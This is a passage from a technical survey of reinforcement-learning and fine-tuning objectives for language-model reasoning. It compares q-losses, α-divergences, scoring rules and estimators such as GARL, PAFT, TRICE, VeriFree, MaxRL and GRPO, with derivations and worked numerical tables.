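This is the law for escaping a cold start, multiplied by the share of wrong labels. The approximation fails at q = 0, because the correct labels have a stronger effect than the wrong ones and $w$ shrinks from any starting value. Lin and Ie also corrupted a fifth of the answers in a real training set, and accuracy fell more at q = 1 than at q = 0.75.

The long-run shares apply only if right and wrong labels compete, either because the same prompt occurs several times or because the model treats similar prompts alike. If a prompt occurs only once, with a wrong label, and the model has enough capacity to memorise it, every q-loss reaches its minimum of 0 when the model always gives the wrong answer. The value of q then affects only how long memorising takes. Raising the wrong answer's probability from 0.0001 to 0.5 takes 8.5 units of time at q = 1 and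 9,998 at q = 0, the same as for a correct label. A low q therefore protects the model only if training stops before it memorises the wrong label, and it delays learning hard but correct answers just as much.

An older proof covers the reinforcement-learning end. As Zhang and Sabuncu recount, Ghosh and colleagues showed that a loss tolerates random label noise if its values over all possible labels add up to a constant. The loss 1 − P has this property. With $c$ labels the sum is $c - 1$, whatever the model predicts. If a share η of the labels is wrong, and the errors fall evenly on the other labels, the average loss on the noisy data is

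$$R_{\text{noisy}} = \left(1 - \frac{\eta c}{c-1}\right) R_{\text{clean}} + \eta$$

For ten labels and 40% noise, this is 0.56 times the clean loss plus 0.4, so the same model minimises both.

Between the ends the sum is not constant, but Zhang and Sabuncu limit the damage. A model that is optimal for the noisy labels has a clean loss that exceeds the lowest possible one by at most

$$\frac{\eta\,(c^{q} - 1)}{(1-q)(c - 1 - \eta c)}$$

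after conversion to the orientation used here. With ten labels and 40% noise, the limit is 0.11 at q = 0.3, their recommended setting, and 1.48 at q = 0.75. The largest possible losses on one example are 1.43 and 4, so the guarantee is much weaker at q = 0.75, even as a proportion.

### Can a value of q cancel the noise exactly?

Statisticians call a loss proper if a model minimises the average loss by predicting the true label probabilities. This is normally desirable, but when some labels are wrong, those probabilities include the errors. *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) proves that no convex proper loss for two labels is robust to random label flips.

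Sypherd, Nock and Sankar (2021), in *Being Properly Improper*, therefore look for a loss with a parameter that can undo the damage. They show that the α-loss, which is the q-loss with q = 1/α, can do so for any single input, if they also allow negative values of α. For labels flipped at random less than half the time, the value that recovers the clean probability is

$$q^* = \frac{\log\big(\tilde p/(1-\tilde p)\big)}{\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)}$$

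where $p$ is the clean probability of the more likely label and $\tilde p$ its probability after the flips. If 20% of labels flip, a clean probability of 0.95 becomes 0.77, and q = 0.41 restores it. A clean probability of 0.7 becomes 0.62 and needs q = 0.58.

No single setting corrects every input, and finding the right one for an input requires knowing its clean probability in advance. Some fixed α above 1, or q below 1, provably improves on the logarithm for this type of noise, but the proof does not give the value. For a mathematics problem with only one right answer, the clean probability is 1 and $q^*$ is 0, so completely removing the errors means giving up the fast escape from a cold start.

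### Minority answers

The majority label also outweighs a minority label when both are legitimate. Suppose the training data for one prompt contain several different answers, with the $k$-th making up a share $a_k$, and let $\pi_k$ be the model's probability for it. Each training example rewards only the answer it contains. The average q-loss is

$$J_q(\pi) = \sum_k a_k \, \frac{1 - \pi_k^{1-q}}{1-q}$$

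To minimise it subject to $\sum_k \pi_k = 1$, we need the derivative with respect to every $\pi_k$ to be the same:

$$a_k\, \pi_k^{-q} = \mu \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi_k = \frac{a_k^{1/q}}{\sum_j a_j^{1/q}}$$

For q above 0, the loss is strictly convex, so this is the only minimum. It is the escort distribution of the data with power 1/q, which raises each answer's share of the data to that power and rescales the results to sum to 1. At q = 0, the loss is linear in the probabilities, and the best model always gives the most common answer.

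| Share in the data | q = 1 | q = 0.75 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.25 | q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 67.2% | 78.3% | 94.0% | 100% |
| 30% | 30% | 26.7% | 19.6% | 5.9% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 6.2% | 2.2% | 0.07% | 0% |

If a check instead accepts all three answers for every example, any mixture of them has a q-loss of 0. Low q suppresses minority answers only when they appear in the data as competing labels.

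Ferrari and Yang derived the escort minimiser for probability densities. The result explains why their estimate of an exponential distribution's rate converges to the true rate divided by q. Raising the density $\lambda e^{-\lambda x}$ to the power 1/q produces an exponential distribution with rate λ/q. Doing the same to a bell curve leaves the mean unchanged and narrows the spread.

Lin and Ie compare q to the sampling temperature, a setting that makes a trained model's outputs more or less varied. Sampling at temperature T raises the model's probabilities to the power 1/T. For answers of one token, a fully trained q = 0.5 model gives the same mixture of answers as a fully trained q = 1 model sampled at temperature 0.5. Sampling the q = 0.5 model at temperature 2 would restore the proportions in the data. The match is not exact for longer answers, because temperature acts on each token separately.

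Raising shares to a positive power never changes their order, so the sharpening doesn't hurt a developer who uses only the model's most likely answer. Sypherd and colleagues prove a related result for two labels: the α-loss leads to the right choice of label for every positive α, even when the probabilities are distorted. The sharpening does matter when a user draws many samples, because less likely answers appear less often. In 16 samples, the 10% answer from the table appears at least once with probability 81% after training at q = 1, but only 30% after training at q = 0.5.

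### Why only the logarithm reproduces the data

The escort result implies that q = 1, the logarithmic loss, is the only proper loss in the family. A forecaster who believes there is an 80% chance of rain minimizes their expected loss by forecasting 80% under q = 1, 94% under q = 0.5, and 100% under q = 0.

*Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) cites a 1979 result by Bernardo that, with more than two possible outcomes, the logarithm is essentially the only proper loss that depends solely on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Any family that applies some function to P and runs from log P to P, whatever its formula, therefore stops being proper as soon as it moves away from the logarithm.

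A proper version has to take the other answers into account. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) gives one called the Tsallis score. With its parameter γ set to 2 − q, the loss on an observed answer $y$ is

$$S_q(y, \pi) = (1-q)\sum_{k} \pi_k^{2-q} - (2-q)\, \pi_y^{1-q}$$

The first term penalizes concentrated distributions just enough to cancel the sharpening. The second is the q-loss, up to a constant and a positive factor. At q = 0, the two terms together give the quadratic score, a version of the Brier score that meteorologists use to grade forecasts.

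*SanSi* (2026) applies this correction at the reinforcement-learning end, to a model that chooses from a list of options. The reward is 1 for a correct choice or 0 for a wrong one, minus the probability the model gave to that choice. For a choice made with probability 0.9, the reward is 0.1 if it is correct and −0.9 if it is wrong. On average, the gradient of this reward is proportional to that of the quadratic score, so the best model assigns each option its true probability instead of always choosing the most likely one.

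In three runs, accuracy was between 71.6% and 71.7%, compared with 71.3% to 72.6% for supervised training. The calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, was lower than for supervised training in every run: 0.093 versus 0.099, 0.071 versus 0.100, and 0.064 versus 0.079. The differences are small, but they suggest that reinforcement learning need not worsen calibration to gain accuracy. Applying the method to a reasoning model would be harder, because training can only estimate the model's probability for an answer.

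### Why an α-divergence has a different minimum

An α-divergence does not sharpen its target. For α strictly between 0 and 1, a weighted geometric mean is never larger than the corresponding arithmetic mean, so

$$\sum_k t_k^{\alpha}\, \pi_k^{1-\alpha} \leq \sum_k \big(\alpha\, t_k + (1-\alpha)\, \pi_k\big) = 1$$

with equality only if $\pi = t$. The divergence is therefore zero when the model equals the target and positive otherwise. If the model can represent the target and training runs to the end, every such α leads to the same model. The parameter affects the result only when the model falls short of the target.

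This appears to contradict the earlier finding that the two objectives coincide when only one output is correct. Each training example here has one correct answer, yet the q-loss leads to the escort distribution and the α-divergence leads to the data distribution. When the data are split 80% to 20% and α and q are both 0.5, the two objectives rank the same pair of models differently.

| Model's probabilities | α-divergence from the data | Average q-loss |
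|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.390 |
| 94.1% and 5.9% | 0.095 | 0.351 |

The q-loss differs from the α-divergence in the table because it compares the model with each observed answer separately, as if that answer were the whole target, and then averages the results. The α-divergence first combines the answers into one target distribution and then compares the model with that distribution. At α = 1, the order of these steps changes the loss only by a constant, but at lower values the power α makes the loss change by more than a constant.

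*Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) uses the first approach. It derives a token-level loss from the α-divergence by treating each observed token as the entire data distribution, which gives the q-loss weight $\pi^{1-\alpha}$. When different tokens follow the same text in the data, minimising this loss produces the escort distribution, whereas minimising the α-divergence to the full token distribution would reproduce the data distribution.

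A short calculation connects the two minima. Let $e$ be the escort distribution of the data and $S = \sum_k a_k^{1/q}$ its normalising constant, so that $a_k = S^q e_k^q$. Substituting this into the average q-loss gives

$$J_q(\pi) = \frac{1 - S^q \sum_k e_k^q\, \pi_k^{1-q}}{1-q} = \frac{1 - S^q}{1-q} + q\, S^q\, D_q(e \,\|\, \pi)$$

Here $D_q$ is the α-divergence with α = q. Apart from constants, the average q-loss is an α-divergence to the escort of the data. Changing q therefore changes both the target and how the loss measures distance to it. In the algorithm of Kruszewski and colleagues, the target is always the base model's distribution over correct outputs, so it stays fixed as α changes.

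With more than one prompt, the factor $S^q$ also affects how heavily each prompt is weighted. At q = 0.5, it is 1 for a prompt whose training answers all agree, 0.82 for an 80–20 split and 0.32 for ten equally common answers. If the model cannot fit every prompt, the q-loss gives less weight to matching the escort on prompts whose training answers vary most. At q = 1, the factor is always 1.

The choice of α can also affect how fast training reaches the shared minimum. In the decomposition of the α-divergence for filtered targets, the term that restores the proportions among correct outputs has α as a factor. At α = 0.01, this term is so weak compared with the pull towards correctness that training may end long before the proportions recover.

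### Uneven success across prompts

Within one prompt, a low q favours common answers over rare ones. Across prompts, as the power means showed, a high q favours even success over uneven success. The q-loss curves upwards as a function of P, with a second derivative of $q P^{-q-1}$, so by Jensen's inequality

$$\text{mean of } \ell_q(P_i) \;\geq\; \ell_q(\bar P)$$

where $\bar P$ is the mean success probability. For q above 0, the two sides are equal only if every prompt has the same success probability. Lin and Ie call the gap a dispersion penalty. For small differences between prompts, it is approximately

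$$\frac{q}{2}\, \bar P^{-q-1} \times \text{variance of } P_i$$

One model might solve one prompt 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, while a second model might solve each prompt half the time.

| | q = 0 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.75 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, 90% and 10% | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 1.20 |
| Average loss, 50% and 50% | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Penalty for unevenness | 0 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
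| Value of a small gain on the 10% prompt relative to the 90% prompt | 1 | 3 | 5.2 | 9 |

At q = 1, a gain of one percentage point on the harder prompt improves the objective even if it comes with a loss of almost nine points on the easier one, as long as the changes are small. At q = 0, the loss can be no more than one point. The penalty disappears if the model can solve every prompt, since all the success probabilities are then 1.

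## How can the objectives between the ends be estimated?

The escape times and minima above assume that training follows the exact gradient of the q-loss. That gradient depends on P, a sum over too many rationales to compute. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{2252}$ possible rationales of 500 tokens, so training has to estimate P and its gradient from a few dozen samples per prompt. Lin and Ie derive two estimators, gradient-amplified RL (GARL) and posterior-attenuated fine-tuning (PAFT), one from each form of the q-loss gradient.

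### Scoring a rationale against a known answer

At a cold start, the usual estimate of P, the fraction of rollouts that pass the check, is nearly always 0, which makes $P^{-q}$ undefined. If the training data contain the text of the correct answer, a better estimate comes from splitting P into two factors:

$$P = \sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\, \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta}[w(z)], \qquad w(z) = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$$

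The model writes only the rationale. The training program then appends the reference answer and computes the probability the model assigns to it, which takes one pass through the network and no further sampling. This probability is the rationale's score, $w$. The mean score over several rationales is an unbiased estimate of P, and it is never exactly 0, because a language model assigns every text a positive probability.

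Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, use the score as the reward in a method called VeriFree. They prove that if only one answer string is correct, the gradient is the same on average as with a right-or-wrong reward, and its variance is no higher. Ordinary RLVR has two sources of randomness, the rationale and the answer. Scoring removes the second by averaging exactly over all answers, a technique called Rao–Blackwellisation. In the multiplication example with P = 0.48, the variance is 0.25 for a right-or-wrong reward and 0.18 for the score. If each rationale fully determined its answer, every score would be 0 or 1 and the variance would not fall.

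The gradient of P is also an average over rationales:

$$\nabla_\theta P = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta}\big[w(z)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z, y^* \mid x)\big]$$

$$\log \pi_\theta(z, y^* \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$$

Each rationale thus contributes an SFT step in which one part raises the probability of the rationale and the other raises the probability of the correct answer after it.

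### GARL and PAFT on four rationales

Suppose the model writes M rationales $z_1, \dots, z_M$ with scores $w_1, \dots, w_M$ and mean score $\bar w$. Let $g_m$ be the SFT gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_m, y^* \mid x)$. GARL starts from the reinforcement-learning form of the gradient, $P^{-q}\, \nabla P$, and substitutes an estimate for each factor:

$$\hat G_{\text{GARL}} = \frac{1}{\bar w^{\,q}} \cdot \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\, g_m$$

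PAFT starts from the likelihood form, $P^{1-q}\, \nabla \log P$. The gradient of log P is the average SFT gradient over the model's posterior, in which a rationale has probability $\pi_\theta(z \mid x)\, w(z) / P$. PAFT samples from it approximately by drawing K rationales from the existing M, with replacement and with chances proportional to their scores. If $r_k$ is the index of the k-th draw, the estimate is

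$$\hat G_{\text{PAFT}} = \bar w^{\,1-q} \cdot \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} g_{r_k}$$

If four rationales have scores of 0.4, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, their mean score is 0.128. With q = 0.75, GARL divides by $0.128^{0.75} = 0.214$, and PAFT multiplies by $0.128^{0.25} = 0.598$.

| Score | Weight on the SFT gradient in GARL | Chance of selection in each PAFT draw | Average weight in PAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
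| 0.4 | 0.468 | 78.3% | 0.468 |
| 0.1 | 0.117 | 19.6% | 0.117 |
| 0.01 | 0.0117 | 1.96% | 0.0117 |
| 0.001 | 0.00117 | 0.196% | 0.00117 |

The average weights agree at every q, because $\bar w^{1-q} \cdot w_m / (M \bar w)$ equals $w_m / (M \bar w^q)$. Individual PAFT steps vary around this average. If four draws select the first rationale three times and the second once, the first has weight 0.448, the second has weight 0.149, and the other two have no effect. All four draws select the first rationale in 38% of cases.

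Scoring makes a large difference here. If we had instead sampled an answer after each of these four rationales and checked each one, all four answers would have failed 53% of the time, leaving the model nothing to learn from.

### What the estimators become at the ends

At q = 0, GARL is VeriFree's estimator. At q = 1, it divides each score by the sum of the scores, which gives the gradient that Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, derived for models that explain an image through hidden variables. They maximise

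$$L_M = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\right] \leq \log P$$

This bound never falls as M grows, and it approaches log P if the weights are bounded. *Importance Weighting and Variational Inference* (2018) attributes the improvement to the mean score being close to zero less often when M is larger. GARL at q = 1 follows the exact gradient of this bound for the M it uses, if we treat the distribution that produced the rationales as fixed.

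At q = 1, PAFT takes unweighted SFT steps on approximate posterior samples. This is expectation-maximisation, as described earlier for SFT on a model's own correct rollouts. At q = 0, it multiplies the same step by the mean score, and the resulting update does not correspond to any standard method.

Zhou and colleagues object to methods that give the answer part of the step a fixed weight of 1. Suppose a rationale concludes that 7 apples are left and the correct answer is 6. A fixed weight trains the model to write 6 after an argument for 7. VeriFree gives this step little weight because the score is low. GARL at q = 1 with a single rationale has the same flaw as the fixed-weight methods, since $w_1 / w_1 = 1$. With more rationales, a bad one gets little weight only if the batch contains a better one.

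### STaR and TRICE

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) prompt a model with a few worked examples to write rationales, keep those that reach the right answer, fine-tune the original model on them, and repeat until accuracy levels off. They derive this as an approximation to maximising expected reward (q = 0), but Lin and Ie place it at q = 1.

Which of these is right depends on how many attempts each prompt gets. As with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, sampling a fixed number of attempts weights prompts in proportion to P, as at q = 0, while sampling until each prompt has one success weights them equally, as at q = 1. STaR does neither, because it picks the most likely token at every position, so a given model either always succeeds on a prompt or always fails. When it fails, Zelikman and colleagues show the model the correct answer as a hint, ask for a rationale that leads to it,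 and train on that rationale with the hint removed. This returns hard prompts to the training set and moves the weighting towards q = 1, but the model might never have written such a rationale without the hint.

*Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) maximises log P directly. Its algorithm, TRICE, stores one rationale per problem. At each step the model writes a new rationale, which replaces the stored one if it reaches the right answer, and training then takes an SFT step on the stored rationale. A problem with P = 0.001 gets a new correct rationale only about once in 1,000 attempts, but once it has one, it contributes a full-strength step every time. But the stored rationale may be one the current model would no longer write. PAFT at q = 1 avoids this by using fresh samples, though it can only choose among the M rationales it has just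 drawn.

TRICE can also use a score $w$ instead of a right-or-wrong check. A new rationale then replaces the stored one with probability $\min(1, w_{\text{new}} / w_{\text{old}})$. If the stored rationale scores 0.1, a new one that scores 0.4 always replaces it, and one that scores 0.01 replaces it 10% of the time.

After training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, STaR could find correct rationales for 80.2% of the training problems and TRICE for 98.8%. Phan and colleagues attribute STaR's neglect of hard problems to the factor P in the expected-reward gradient. The comparison does not isolate the effect of that factor, because STaR also trains for many steps on one fixed set of rationales and nearly memorises them.

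They also tried training a second model, a guide that sees the correct answer, to propose rationales. This requires weighting each rationale by its probability under the main model divided by its probability under the guide. The ratio is a product over tokens and usually shrinks with length, so training favoured short rationales and sometimes ended with empty ones. With more careful tuning, the guide learned to write what the main model would have written and then append the correct answer, whether or not it followed from the reasoning. In one run, the KL divergence between the guide and the main model was 0.61 over the reasoning and 42.5 over the final answer. GARL and PAFT avoid this ratio by sampling from the main model, but rarely find a good rationale on a hard prompt.

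### Bias

GARL and PAFT have the same average, but this average differs from the true gradient at every q above 0. The mean score and the mean of $w_m g_m$ are each correct on average, but the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages. To find the size of the error, Lin and Ie expand the amplification factor around P:

$$\bar w^{-q} \approx P^{-q} - q P^{-q-1} (\bar w - P) + \tfrac{1}{2} q(q+1) P^{-q-2} (\bar w - P)^2$$

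They multiply this by the mean of $w_m g_m$ and take the average. The squared term contributes the variance of the scores divided by M. The linear term contributes a covariance, because a batch with unusually high scores also has an unusually large gradient. Together they give

$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{q}{M P^{q+1}} \left[\frac{q+1}{2}\, \mathrm{Var}(w)\, \nabla_\theta \log P - \mathrm{Cov}(w g, w)\right]$$

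Scores never exceed 1, so their variance is at most P. If the gradients of the log-probabilities are bounded, the covariance is also at most proportional to P. The bracket then cancels one power of P and leaves a bias of order

$$\frac{q}{M P^{q}}$$

The factor $P^{-q}$ that speeds up the escape from a cold start also increases the bias, which is of order $q/(MP^q)$ with M rationales. For P = 0.01 and M = 32, this expression equals 0.16 at q = 0.5, 0.74 at q = 0.75 and 3.1 at q = 1. Lin and Ie take this as a reason to expect the best results between the ends. However, the true gradient also grows with q, in proportion to $P^{1-q}$. The bias relative to the true gradient is of order $q/(MP)$, so at any q above 0, the number of rationales needed to keep the relative error fixed is proportional to 1/P.

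This approximation requires MP to be well above 1. At the cold starts in Lin and Ie's experiments, MP was below one in a million, so the formula can't be relied on there. To see what can happen when successes are rare, suppose 1% of a model's rationales lead to the correct answer with certainty and the rest have a score of $10^{-6}$. With 16 rationales per step, 85% of batches contain no good rationale. The true gradient gives the bad rationales 0.01% of the total weight at every q, but the average GARL step does not.

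| | q = 0 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.75 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total weight in a batch with no good rationale | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 1 |
| Total weight in a batch with one good rationale | 0.063 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average share of weight on bad rationales | 0.01% | 2.2% | 26% | 85% |

At q = 1, the weights add up to 1 whatever the scores are, so a batch without a good rationale causes as large a step as a batch with one. With 1,000 rationales per step, almost every batch would contain a good one, so the problem would nearly disappear.

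The large steps on bad rationales also let a model escape when it has no good rationales. The answer part of each step teaches the model the text and format of correct answers, but at low q it is too small to matter. The rationale part reinforces whichever rationales scored best in the batch, even if they did so by chance.

Lin and Ie did not run PAFT at a cold start because, they say, $P^{1-q}$ is close to 0 there and suppresses its gradient. This cannot be the whole explanation, because GARL's average step is exactly as small. They give a better reason in their list of limitations, which is that when one rationale scores far above the others, nearly all of PAFT's draws select it.

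### Reducing the noise

Even an unbiased estimate can be too noisy to train on. Like α-DPG, GARL therefore subtracts a baseline. For the rationale $z_m$, Lin and Ie compute the mean score of the other M − 1 rationales, $\bar w_{\neg m}$, and use

$$c_m = \frac{w_m}{\bar w^{\,q}} - \big(\bar w_{\neg m}\big)^{1-q}$$

as the weight on $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_m \mid x)$. Leaving out $z_m$ makes the baseline independent of it. Since the gradient of the log-probability of a sampled rationale averages to 0, the subtraction does not change the average step or its bias. The same is not true of the gradient for the reference answer, so that part of the step keeps its original weight. For the four rationales above, the centred weights are:

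| Score | q = 0 | q = 0.75 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 1.43 | 2.13 |
| 0.1 | −0.04 | −0.14 | −0.22 |
| 0.01 | −0.16 | −0.59 | −0.92 |
| 0.001 | −0.17 | −0.64 | −0.99 |

Training now lowers the probability of the last three rationales. PAFT has no negative weights, so it lowers their probability only by raising that of others.

TRICE similarly reduces noise by subtracting the gradient for the newly written rationale, multiplied by an estimate of the success rate. If the estimate is 90%, a correct new rationale gets a weight of 0.1. If the new rationale is wrong, the stored one gets a weight of 1 and the new one gets −0.9. The variance falls to zero as the model approaches perfect accuracy on the training set.

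Resampling always adds noise or leaves it unchanged. Given one set of M rationales, PAFT's average is the GARL estimate without a baseline, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{PAFT}) = \mathrm{Var}(\text{GARL}) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\text{PAFT} \mid \text{the } M \text{ rationales})\big]$$

In return, resampling can save computation. Scoring a rationale takes only a forward pass, while training on it also takes a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation. Burda and colleagues selected one sample in proportion to its weight and ran the backward pass only on that one. With many samples, this cut the arithmetic by a factor of about 3, which they judged worth the extra noise. In their PAFT runs, Lin and Ie resampled as many rationales as they had first sampled, so they were not aiming for this saving.

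A common measure of how many rationales effectively contribute is $(\sum w_m)^2 / \sum w_m^2$. It equals M when all scores are equal and 1 when a single rationale dominates. For the four rationales it is 1.5. In a PAFT run with 32 rationales and full instructions in the prompt, Lin and Ie measured an average of 66% of M, or about 21 rationales, up to peak accuracy.

### Very small scores

A score is a product of token probabilities, so it can be too small for a computer to store. Two rationales might have log-scores of −140 and −142. The scores themselves are around $10^{-61}$ and $10^{-62}$, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 0, and GARL would then divide 0 by 0. The remedy is to keep the logarithms and factor out the largest one:

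$$\log \bar w = -140 + \log\frac{1 + e^{-2}}{2} = -140.57$$

The weight $w_m / \bar w^q$ is then $e^{\log w_m - q \log \bar w}$. At q = 1 the two weights are 1.76 and 0.24. At q = 0.75 the larger weight is about $10^{-15}$, which a computer can store.

Weights can also become large. If one rationale has a score of 1 and the rest have scores near 0, its weight is about $M^q$, or 13.5 for 32 rationales at q = 0.75. Lin and Ie therefore divide every step by $M^q$, which keeps the centred weights between −1 and 1. Because $M^q$ is the same for every prompt, dividing by it acts like lowering the learning rate, and Adam largely cancels the effect.

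### When there is no reference answer to score

Both estimators need the text of a correct answer. A mathematics dataset usually supplies one, but software tests and proof checkers only accept or reject what the model writes.

Even when a reference answer exists, the score covers only one way of writing it. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model that has written some rationale then answers 8/5 half the time and 1.6 another 40% of the time. A check that accepts both forms passes 90% of its answers, but the score against the reference 8/5 is 0.5, and training on that score pushes the model away from 1.6. They found that one reference per question was enough in practice, since a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 46.9% on MMLU-Pro with VeriFree and 47.0% with a second model judging the answers. The problem is harder for longer outputs. Phan and colleagues mention summaries, where a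 good outline can lead to many acceptable texts, so the exact reference remains unlikely even after a good outline.

The reference also has to join the rationale at a token boundary. The last bracket of an answer tag can merge with neighboring characters into one token, so the same text may split into different tokens in the model's output and in the reference. Zhou and colleagues end the rationale just before the last bracket of the opening answer tag, because no token in standard vocabularies crosses that point.

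With a pass-or-fail check, each score is 0 or 1. If all the rollouts for a prompt fail, the mean score is 0 and GARL's step is undefined for that prompt. The method of Tajwar and colleagues works with such rewards, but it also learns nothing from a prompt until at least one rollout succeeds.

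## Can the number of samples do the interpolating?

For tasks with only a pass-or-fail check, Tajwar and colleagues propose in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* that the number of rollouts per prompt can do the interpolating in place of the parameter q. With one rollout per prompt, their method, MaxRL, follows the gradient of expected reward on average. With more rollouts, it approaches the gradient of log P.

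### Log P as a series of pass@k terms

The derivation starts by writing log P in powers of the failure probability:

$$\log P = \log\big(1 - (1-P)\big) = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-P)^k}{k}$$

The power $(1-P)^k$ is the chance that k outputs all fail, which equals 1 minus pass@k. Differentiating each term gives

$$\nabla_\theta \log P = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\, \nabla_\theta\, \text{pass@}k = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} (1-P)^{k-1}\, \nabla_\theta P$$

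The gradient of log P is therefore a sum of the gradients of pass@1, pass@2, pass@3 and so on, with weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The first term alone is the gradient of P, so ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a first-order approximation to log P. Keeping T terms gives a geometric series with the gradient weight

$$\sum_{k=1}^{T} (1-P)^{k-1} = \frac{1 - (1-P)^T}{P}$$

For a prompt with P = 0.5, the full weight is 2, and four terms give 1.875. For P = 0.001, the full weight is 1,000. One term gives a weight of 1 and 16 terms give 15.9, while reaching 900 takes about 2,300 terms.

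### Dividing by the number of successes

Suppose the model writes N outputs for a prompt and K of them are correct. REINFORCE adds up the SFT gradients of the correct outputs and divides by N. MaxRL divides the same sum by K, and takes no step if K is 0:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i \text{ correct}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid x)$$

The average of this step is exactly the gradient of the series cut at N terms. To see why, take the cases K ≥ 1 and K = 0 separately. If there is at least one success, the successes are independent draws from the model's correct outputs, and the average SFT gradient over those outputs is the gradient of log P. If there is none, the step is 0. The overall average is therefore the gradient of log P times the chance of at least one success:

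$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g] = \big(1 - (1-P)^N\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log P = \frac{1 - (1-P)^N}{P}\, \nabla_\theta P$$

With P = 0.001 and N = 16, that chance is 1.59%, and 1.59% of 1,000 is 15.9. Extra rollouts make the estimate less noisy in both REINFORCE and MaxRL, but they change the objective only in MaxRL.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* that a finite N changes the objective only by reducing the weight of rarely solved prompts. If P is well above 1/N, at least one sample almost certainly succeeds, and the prompt gets nearly its full weight of 1/P. If P is well below 1/N, the weight is about N whatever P is. With 16 rollouts, prompts with P = 0.0001 and P = 0.000001 both have a weight of about 16, whereas log P would give the second one 100 times the weight of the first. MaxRL thus weights easier prompts as q = 1 does and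 the hardest ones as q = 0 does with a learning rate 16 times higher, and no single q has this effect.

In practice, MaxRL also subtracts the mean reward, which gives each output the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_N)}{\text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_N)}$$

This is GRPO with the mean in place of the standard deviation in the denominator, a change of one line of code.

| Correct outputs out of 16 | MaxRL, correct | MaxRL, wrong | GRPO, correct | GRPO, wrong |
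|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | −1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 15 | 0.07 | −1 | 0.26 | −3.87 |

The two algorithms agree when half the outputs are correct. MaxRL reacts more strongly to a rare success, and GRPO to a rare failure.

### One frame for the gradient weights

Davis and Recht had earlier found a general rule that covers all these algorithms. Suppose an algorithm weights each rollout by its own result and by the number $s$ of correct outputs among the other N − 1. A correct rollout gets the weight $b_s$ and a wrong one $a_s$. Only the difference between them matters on average, because giving every output the same weight produces an average step of 0. The other rollouts are independent of this one, so $s$ follows a binomial distribution, and the average step is $h'(P)\, \nabla_\theta P$ with

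$$h'(P) = \sum_{s=0}^{N-1} (b_s - a_s) \binom{N-1}{s} P^s (1-P)^{N-1-s}$$

The algorithm therefore performs gradient ascent on a function $h$ of the success probability $P$, and $h$ increases with $P$ as long as correct outputs get more weight than wrong ones. REINFORCE has $b_s = 1$ and $a_s = 0$, so $h$ is $P$. Dividing by the number of successes means $b_s = N/(s+1)$, which gives the truncated series. For GRPO with very large groups, $h$ is $2\arcsin\sqrt{P}$, whose derivative is the factor $1/\sqrt{P(1-P)}$. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation would give a function close to the log-odds, $\log(P/(1-P))$.

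The sum is a polynomial in P, so it stays finite as P approaches 0. With a fixed number of rollouts, therefore, no algorithm of this kind can exactly reproduce 1/P or the q-loss weight $P^{-q}$ derived earlier for any q between 0 and 1.

| Objective | Gradient weight | P = 0.001 | P = 0.1 | P = 0.5 | P = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| q-loss, q = 0.5 | $P^{-0.5}$ | 31.6 | 3.16 | 1.41 | 1.01 |
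| q-loss, q = 0.75 | $P^{-0.75}$ | 178 | 5.62 | 1.68 | 1.01 |
| log P | $1/P$ | 1,000 | 10 | 2 | 1.01 |
| Series cut at T = 16 | $(1-(1-P)^{16})/P$ | 15.9 | 8.15 | 2.00 | 1.01 |
| GRPO, very large groups | $1/\sqrt{P(1-P)}$ | 31.6 | 3.33 | 2 | 10.1 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | from the sum above | 3.9 | 2.85 | 1.93 | 3.73 |
| pass@16 | $16(1-P)^{15}$ | 15.8 | 3.29 | 0.0005 | 0 |

GRPO resembles q = 0.5 only at low P. It gives a prompt with P = 0.99 five times the weight of one with P = 0.5.

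With 16 rollouts each, MaxRL gives a prompt with P = 0.001 about four times the weight that GRPO does. The formulas alone would have GRPO weighting the hardest prompts twice as much as MaxRL, but GRPO's formula assumes a very large group. In a group of 16, a rare success usually comes alone and gets an advantage of $\sqrt{15}$, so GRPO's average weight at P = 0.001 is only 3.9.

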